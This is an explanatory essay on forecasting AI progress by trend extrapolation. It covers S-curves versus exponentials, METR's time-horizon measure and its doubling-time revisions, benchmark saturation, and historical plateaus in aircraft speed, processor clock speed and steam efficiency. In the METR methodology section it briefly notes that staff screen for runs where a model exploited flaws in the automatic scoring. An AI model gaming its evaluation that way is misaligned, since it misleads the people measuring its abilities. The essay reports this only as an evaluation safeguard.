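# Will AI keep improving? How far a trend can be extended, and how to say that a forecast may age

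## What is assumed when a trend is extended

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a quantity will keep changing as it has so far. Demographers use it to forecast birth rates, and energy analysts use it to forecast the spread of solar power. In artificial intelligence, the quantity may be a test score, the computing power used to train a model, or the length of the tasks a system can finish unaided. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of why the quantity changes. But the forecast holds only if the causes continue as before, and extending the trend doesn't test whether they will.

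People make the same kind of assumption in claims that involve no graph. Around August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* said AI was no closer than humans to solving the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, famous math questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The evidence was decent, since OpenAI had tried its new model, Astra, on such problems and failed. But that was evidence only about what Astra could do at the time. In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, worked out with Anthropic's model Claude, of another of the six, the Riemann hypothesis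 about prime numbers. The maintainers of the programming language Lean and its mathematical library, which let a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The obvious fix is to write that AI cannot do X *yet*. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown did so that August, and thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*: "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)." The remark aged very well. But adding "yet" turns a description into a forecast, because most readers will take it to mean that AI will overcome the limit fairly soon. Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, recalls that the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots doing the housework, which were supposedly coming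 soon to every home. The exhibits moved to Disney World and carried the same claim for another 30 years. At any point in those decades, "robots cannot yet do the housework" would have sounded modest but misled people.

People have made both errors about matrix multiplication, which combines two n-by-n grids of numbers into a third. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications, and for centuries people thought that nothing faster was possible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying a pair of two-by-two grids requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Cutting a large grid into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the count to about n^2.81.

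Expectations then reversed, and most experts came to think that the exponent would end at 2, as IFLScience reported. It cannot go lower, because the answer alone has n² entries. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine. Strassen, when a colleague asked, thought it could not be done. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no exact algorithm can bring the exponent below 9/4, or 2.25, as Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The result contradicts a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. If OpenAI's proof is correct, anyone who wrote "nobody has reached exponent 2 yet" was hoping, in good faith, for something impossible.

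### Four claims that pass for one

"AI will keep improving" can mean any of these:

- The technology will improve somewhat.
- It will improve at the past rate.
- It will overcome one particular limit.
- It will improve without end.

Arguments about AI often begin with evidence for one of these and end with a conclusion about another.

It takes little evidence to predict that a technology will improve *somewhat*. It is enough that one source of gains still works and somebody has a reason to pursue it. The prediction is nearly certain if a better version exists but has not been released. Astra, which solved ten open mathematics problems before its release, was such a version in August 2026. Even a prediction of some improvement can be wrong, as with airspeed, where the record has stood for decades.

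Forecasting improvement *at the past rate* requires much more. The forecaster needs a series of measurements on a scale that has stayed the same, and some reason to think that whatever drove the past improvement will continue with equal force. Lately the past rate has been too low a guess, though people usually worry that it is too high. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) revisited projections published in March 2025 of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026, and found them too slow. Forecasts can also overshoot. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by two people behind the scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put the real pace on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%.

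Extending a trend also requires choosing which part of the past to extend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through intermediate steps before they answer. For those three measures, a forecaster could extend either the older rate or the newer, faster one. By November the choice mattered more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

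A forecaster who claims that AI will overcome a particular limit needs evidence about what causes that limit and whether anyone knows a way past it. The general trend is weak evidence, because an average can rise for years while one item in it doesn't improve. The mathematician Trefor Bazett points out in The Decoder that AI does far better in some areas of mathematics, such as graph theory, than in others. A run of results in graph theory would therefore be a poor guide to progress in other areas.

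The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) handles this kind of claim more carefully than most. It says that AI systems recombine existing ideas very well but have not built substantial new theories. Its two authors are confident that AI will do so someday, but they have no idea whether it will take months, years or decades, though they guess sooner rather than later. This separates *whether* from *when*, two questions that the word "yet" combines. The essay gives no reason for this confidence except that earlier abilities appeared without anyone having designed them.

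### Exponential growth and the curve that bends

No physical quantity can improve without end, as critics of extrapolation most like to point out. How much that matters depends on some arithmetic.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its speed is easiest to state as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years and about a thousandfold in ten. On an ordinary graph, the line seems flat for a long time and then shoots up. Forecasters like to use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, because exponential growth then appears as a straight line that they can extend with a ruler.

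An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a height called its ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, often called a sigmoid. In an epidemic, the standard example, each patient infects others and cases multiply until most people have caught the disease and few are left to infect. Growth, in absolute units, speeds up until the inflection point and slows down after it. On a logistic curve, that point is halfway to the ceiling.

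The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year. One keeps doubling, and the other two follow logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
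| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 14,078 |

For the first four years nobody could tell the three curves apart. In year 6 the lower S-curve is 6% below the exponential, a gap that modest measurement error would hide. A logistic curve falls short of its early exponential by about the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 20% of the ceiling it is 20% short, and at the inflection point, around year 10 here, it is half the exponential's value. So the ceiling can be detected in the data only once the quantity has reached a fair share of it. The curve with the higher ceiling still looks exponential in year 10, when the other has passed its inflection point.

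This weakens a common objection. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes the commentator Ethan Mollick for calling AI progress exponential while conceding that it is "technically" logistic, and insists that the difference is not minor. That is right over the long run. For a forecast of the next few years, the difference may be enormous or too small to see, depending on how far away the ceiling is, and knowing that the curve is logistic is not enough to work out that distance.

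We can be certain that a trend has a ceiling without knowing when the trend will reach it. If data centres draw a thousandth of a fixed supply of electricity and their use doubles every year, they will need all of it in about ten years. If they draw only a millionth, they will need all of it in about twenty. Growth must stop in both cases, but five more years of it would stay well below the limit. The time left on an exponential path is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the ceiling, so an estimate of the ceiling that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by about ten doubling times.

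Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also objects that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is true but gives no date. It prefers understanding the process that generates the trend. For cases of total ignorance, it proposes Lindy's Law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the median guess is that it will last another seven years, and the essay puts the chance that it will last less than two more years at 22%. The same formula gives a 42% chance of a change within five years.

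Those numbers are less reliable than they look. Lindy's Law counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and according to Epoch AI's analysis, most measures changed shape with reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within five years rises to about 71%, though the trend could bend upwards. Lindy's Law is a fair answer to someone who is sure the trend must bend right now, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what drives the trend.

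A quantity can improve without end and still never reach the level people want. OpenAI showed in October 2026 that algorithms for matrix multiplication can have exponents as close to 2.25 as anyone likes. Someone could keep making smaller and smaller improvements towards 2.25 without ever reaching 2.2.

### What kind of limit it is

A plateau is a long period in which a measure of performance or cost hardly improves, and it is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Between 2012 and 2020, the best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell only from 2.372873 to 2.3728596. Every gain in those years, and for decades before, came from refining one approach, the "laser method". Umans told Quanta Magazine that this family of methods was unlikely to reach 2, but the task itself still had room for improvement, and the October 2026 result lowered the exponent to 2.25. Airspeed went through several such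 changes of method, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, with each new kind of engine taking over as the old one reached its limit.

Only physical and mathematical limits justify the word "never". OpenAI's November proof, for example, shows that an exponent below 2.25 is impossible on any budget. Such limits are rarer than people suppose, and a forecaster who invokes one should be able to name the law or theorem.

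Most other limits depend on what people will pay for, want or permit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets could go no faster and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop what might come next. Predicting the second reason required knowledge of economics, not just engineering. Cost tends to stop being a limit as prices fall. Demand becomes a limit when a product runs out of new buyers, and sales then flatten even though the factory could make more. A legislature can impose or lift a legal limit in a day, and the earlier data may show no sign of the change.

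Limits of measurement can also make a graph diverge from the ability it tracks. A test score cannot pass 100%, however good the systems get. A graph can also climb faster than the usefulness people infer from it. METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that real tasks are messier than test tasks and that horizons on them are far shorter. By Naam's reading, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extensions of METR's chart.

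That dispute affects how to judge claims that AI cannot do something. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, an international safety report said in early 2026 that AI systems "cannot carry out lengthy projects autonomously". Nobody can tell whether or when that stopped being true without putting a number on "lengthy" and choosing between test tasks and real work.

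For this reason, a forecaster does best to choose the measure before drawing any line. The next step is to look at how often and why improvement has stopped in other technologies, and at which way people's past forecasts tend to err. It is worth extending the trend only after that, with error bars, while testing whether it has begun to bend and asking what drives it and what could run out. Communicating the forecast then involves finding out how quickly facts about AI go out of date, learning what readers take from charts and from words like "likely", and wording the statement so that it holds up whether or not AI gets past the limit it describes.

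## Choosing a measure that can be extrapolated

Most AI tests are scored as a percentage, which is hard to extrapolate because it can't exceed 100%. As a score nears that limit, its growth has to slow, however fast the system is improving. If a system's odds of answering a typical question correctly double every year, starting from even odds, its scores in successive years are 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3, and the graph looks like the top half of an S-curve, even though the odds doubled every year.

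Mistakes in the answer key make real scores flatten even sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a test covering subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's scores rose from 43.9% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 by 2023, but only to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can get much above 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

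The bottom of the scale has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. A test separates models only in the middle of its scale, and models now pass through the middle quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, the best score was 13.4% at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave a score of 74.2% with tools. A straight line through those scores passes 100% during 2027, which is impossible, so scores have to start rising more slowly before then. That slowdown will be very little evidence about AI itself.

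Scores bunch together as they approach 100%, and plotting the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage partly corrects for this. But near 100% the odds depend on a handful of questions, some of them faulty, so forecasters prefer a measure with no upper limit.

### How METR gets a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, usually given at 50% success. It has no fixed upper limit because there is always a longer task, at least in principle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a model's time horizon is calculated from its results on a collection of tasks.

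METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It hires skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times), which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). But for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

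The AI system then tries each task six times. Its own speed doesn't count. Staff look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring, and METR then fits a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* equals α/β.

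The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over about three and a half doublings of task length, so each doubling cuts them by about a third.

METR plots each system's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The regression that estimates each system's horizon does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this point because it means the exponential growth is a finding, not a product of the method.

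METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work unattended. It also isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split up. The scale is therefore unbounded only as long as someone can find longer coherent tasks and say how long they take.

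### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

METR's doubling time has fallen from one announcement to the next, and it is tempting to read the sequence as acceleration. The March 2025 figure was about seven months, for the years 2019 to 2025. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times, with METR's error ranges where it gave them, were:

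| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure borrows the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.

AI itself hardly differs between the two columns. METR changed the tasks and used fewer models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Within each column, only the starting date changes, and it affects the doubling time even more than METR's revisions did.

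The "about four months" quoted in 2026 is the 131-day figure. METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the update's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. But 3.6 months is 109 days, the same figure the original tasks had already produced for models since 2024. The drop from four months to 3.6 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that progress sped up in 2026. Faisal's article also gives four months as the finding of the original chart, but that figure leaves out the slower years before 2023.

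A forecast depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. In April 2026, Lee assumed a doubling time of six or seven months and expected AI to manage week-long tasks some time in 2027.

Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Saturation widens the error range on METR's test, rather than bunching scores together as it does on a percentage test. When METR added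 Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many good programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Even in the early 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to build tasks that could measure the year's later models. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It added tasks estimated to take people far longer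 than the original ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the weak human data matters by rerunning the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole line moves up on a logarithmic scale, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

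### What one doubling is worth

A straight line on METR's chart means that horizons grow by equal multiples, but those multiples aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. METR's regression assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t*, where *t* is task length, with a curve that could bend but never go down. They fitted it repeatedly with about a fifth of the task families left out and checked how well it predicted success on those families. Their versions were more accurate than the log₂ *t* version on all 12 measures, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems from around the time of GPT-4.

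The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This is less of a problem for METR's trend than it first seems. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each system's ability without using human completion times, and once rescaled, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's line may therefore track general ability at software tasks quite well, even if some of its times in minutes are wrong. If so, the line better supports a prediction that ability will keep rising than a prediction that AI will do month-long projects by a certain date, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length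 beyond the 30 hours or so covered by the tasks they studied. The rise in difficulty could flatten again or get much steeper.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), introduced by Ho and colleagues, doesn't use human time. It combines many tests into one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability in a single calculation. Results from models run on both an old test and a newer one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test saturates. The index covers a broader range than METR's programming tasks and doesn't depend on a few very long ones. Its drawback is that outsiders can't tell what a point on the scale means, or picture how a system that scores 14 points higher would be better.

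Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb for comparing these rates with METR's chart: about five ECI points went with each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. Both are very close to METR's figures, but they don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

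Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). A test can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small increase in score may correspond to a large gain in capability or hardly any. If so, whether AI is accelerating has no answer on such a scale, since stretching the axis unevenly could turn a straight line into a curve that steepens. The objection is right about abstract ability, but it has less force against forecasts of the score itself, such as the best model's score next December, or against measures that people care about directly, like the cost of a finished piece of work.

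### Reliability, messy work and judgment

After METR added Mythos, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and that a graph based on it can't address reliability, the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that it expects the same at higher levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it comes from the far end of the curve, where there is little data to fit, but it shows how much the choice of threshold can matter.

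Marcus also pointed out that Mythos had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. Forecasters can therefore continue a series for a while at a stricter threshold. Naam reads the 80% horizon for Mythos as four hours, when the 50% figure was already in the unreliable range.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's choice of tasks and of the people it timed on them. METR had scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors that make real work harder, such as a changing environment or a mistake that can't be undone. No model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. He adds that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest set have public solutions, which models may have memorised. He also objects that METR found its programmers mainly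 through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

The pay is probably the weakest of these complaints, because METR also paid bonuses for speed and a uniform slowdown wouldn't change the doubling time. Memorised solutions are more worrying, because they could help newer models more than older ones and so create part of the trend. METR concedes that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work and not just whether it passes an automatic check. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the hours measured on one kind of task to another.

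METR's November update tested judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same article says METR rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than being useful. Either way, the results are improving, but a handful of verdicts from METR's own staff are far too few to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish.

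Naam goes furthest in comparing horizons with real work. He estimates, from figures on tasks that staff at Google and OpenAI gave to AI agents, that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

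Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messiness and everything else. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's recent pace *if* performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the test.

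Naam argues that it doesn't, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew so slowly over the summer. The company's own figures are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to those numbers, placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than in METR's recent figures. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

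Four rounded percentages can't support precise estimates, especially at 80%, which is well outside the two bands. Still, they suggest how Naam could be right about 80% without progress on real work having stalled. The agents got much better at long tasks but only a little more dependable on short ones, so the curve became flatter. These percentages also count against METR's expectation that the trend will look the same at every level of reliability.

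Data from real use has its own weakness because the tasks can change over time. As the models improved, OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they handed over, a possibility the company raised, according to ixbt.com. If people give harder tasks to a better tool, the success rate understates its progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so a shift in the mix could change the average even if the success rate for each kind of task stayed the same.

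### Is it the technology or the test?

When a trend line flattens or shoots up, the first thing to check is how much room the test has left. A score stuck at 92% on MMLU is no evidence that AI has stalled, because the test's faulty questions keep every model from scoring higher. Two years stuck at 50% on a test with sound questions would be much better evidence of a stall. On a measure like METR's, a sudden widening of the error range is the sign that the test is running out of hard enough tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above the previous trend in February 2026, but one task could have moved its horizon from 8 hours to 20, so Lee was right that nobody could yet call it a real acceleration.

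A forecaster should also check whether the test itself changed. New tasks, a new scoring rule or better tools for the AI can each bend the trend line when they are introduced. To account for this, a forecaster can run the same models on both versions, as METR did with the 14 models it re-estimated, and compare growth only within one version and over the same years. Without those overlapping results, a forecaster might have mistaken the drop from 165 days to 131 for a change in AI.

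If the technology's rate of progress has changed, the change should also show up at more than one level of reliability, and it should remain when any one task is removed. If the 50% horizon grows quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly, as in the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, then "AI is accelerating" and "AI is barely more reliable" can both be fair descriptions, and forecasters have to state which one they are predicting.

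Testing models in other subjects is the best way to avoid mistaking a change in one subject for a general one. The speed-up that Epoch AI found on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it could easily have missed one because the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. For now, there is good evidence of acceleration on work that a machine can check, but little evidence of it elsewhere.

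Most people care about performance on real work, which is also the hardest to compare across models. The published figures from OpenAI and Google depend on which tasks staff chose to delegate that month, so a rise could reflect better models or more ambitious users. A company would get far more informative figures by giving every new model the same sample of the company's tasks, including messy ones.

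## Technologies whose improvement stopped, and what stopped them

Progress on a sound measure can still stop. In the best-known cases from other technologies, a physical limit was rarely the cause, and in nearly all of them another measure of the same technology kept improving for decades.

### Aircraft speed

In November 1945 a Gloster Meteor, an early British jet, set a world speed record of about 975 km/h. In May 1965 the American YF-12 reached 3,331 km/h, so the record had doubled roughly every 11 years. A closely related aircraft, the SR-71 Blackbird, raised it by only 6%, to 3,530 km/h, in July 1976, and no piloted jet has officially gone faster since.

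The 1945–65 trend in aircraft speed, if extended, would have reached 28,000 km/h by about 1999. An object moving that fast is in orbit, so the trend was certain to fail within 35 years, and it failed almost immediately.

One reason is heat. When air piles up against the front of a fast aircraft, its temperature rises to about

T₀ = T (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere T is about 217 K, or −56°C. At Mach 2 the formula gives 118°C, which an aluminium aircraft can stand. At the SR-71's Mach 3.2 it gives nearly 390°C, which is why its builders used titanium, and at Mach 6 about 1,500°C. The same hot air enters the engine.

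Astral Codex Ten attributes the stall in the airspeed record to the limits of ramjets, which is slightly inaccurate. The SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. In October 1967 a pilot had already flown twice as fast in the X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber. Engineers could therefore build something faster, but air forces had less and less use for it. Missiles were replacing fast bombers, and satellites later took over much of the spying. President Kennedy cut the Mach 3 B-70 bomber back to a research project in 1961, so anyone following defence budgets had a warning four years before the YF-12 set its record.

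The warning signs were even clearer for supersonic passenger flight. Concorde entered service in January 1976, cruising at about 2,180 km/h, and made its last commercial flight in October 2003. It carried about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. Airlines had once held options on more than 70 Concordes. But Congress stopped funding Boeing's rival design in 1971, Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land that year because of the noise. Only the British and French national airlines took delivery. An observer could have foreseen most of this three years before Concorde entered service, but a graph of aircraft speed would not have shown it.

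The US ban on supersonic flight over land may not last, since in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift it. The high fuel cost of supersonic flight is harder to eliminate. Most passengers wanted cheaper seats more than faster ones. Today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 of 1958, but new models in 2014 burned roughly 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than new models in 1968.

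### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz (million steps per second) in early 1994, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every two years. Intel cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz version that same autumn. Its fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, a gain of about 60% in two decades. At the earlier rate, clock speed would have increased several hundredfold.

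The earlier trend depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974. The power that a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension to 70% of its former size and lowers the voltage by the same proportion. C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to about half, while f can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half as much power. It also takes up half as much area, so the chip runs 40% faster and gets no hotter.

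The rule works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on by a tenth of a volt increases the leak about tenfold. By around 2005, chips ran at about one volt, and designers couldn't go much lower. If V stays the same in the calculation above, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one did, but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

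The plateau in processor clock speeds was probably the most predictable. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that a transistor's turn-off behavior doesn't scale down with its size. In February 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned a conference of chip engineers that, on current trends, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Intel nevertheless expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually. In 2003 the problem was visible on a graph of heat but not on a graph of clock speeds, which would still have shown exponential growth.

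Meanwhile transistor counts kept rising, from 125 million on a 2004 Pentium 4 to 16 billion on Apple's M1 laptop chip in 2020, doubling about every 2.3 years. Designers used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once. This did little for programs whose steps have to run one after another, but it helped neural networks a great deal because they consist largely of multiplications that can run side by side. A forecaster who measured computing progress only by clock speed would have missed the hardware gains behind modern AI.

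### Steam power near its physical limit

American power stations converted about 4% of the energy in their fuel into electricity in 1900, 24% in 1950 and 32% by the early 1960s. Sixty years later, the average steam station still converts only about 33%.

Physics does set a limit here, and people have known the formula since the 19th century. No engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold can have an efficiency above

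1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins. For steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, this comes to 66%. A real steam plant takes in much of its heat while the water is still far below 600°C, so its practical ceiling is nearer 50%.

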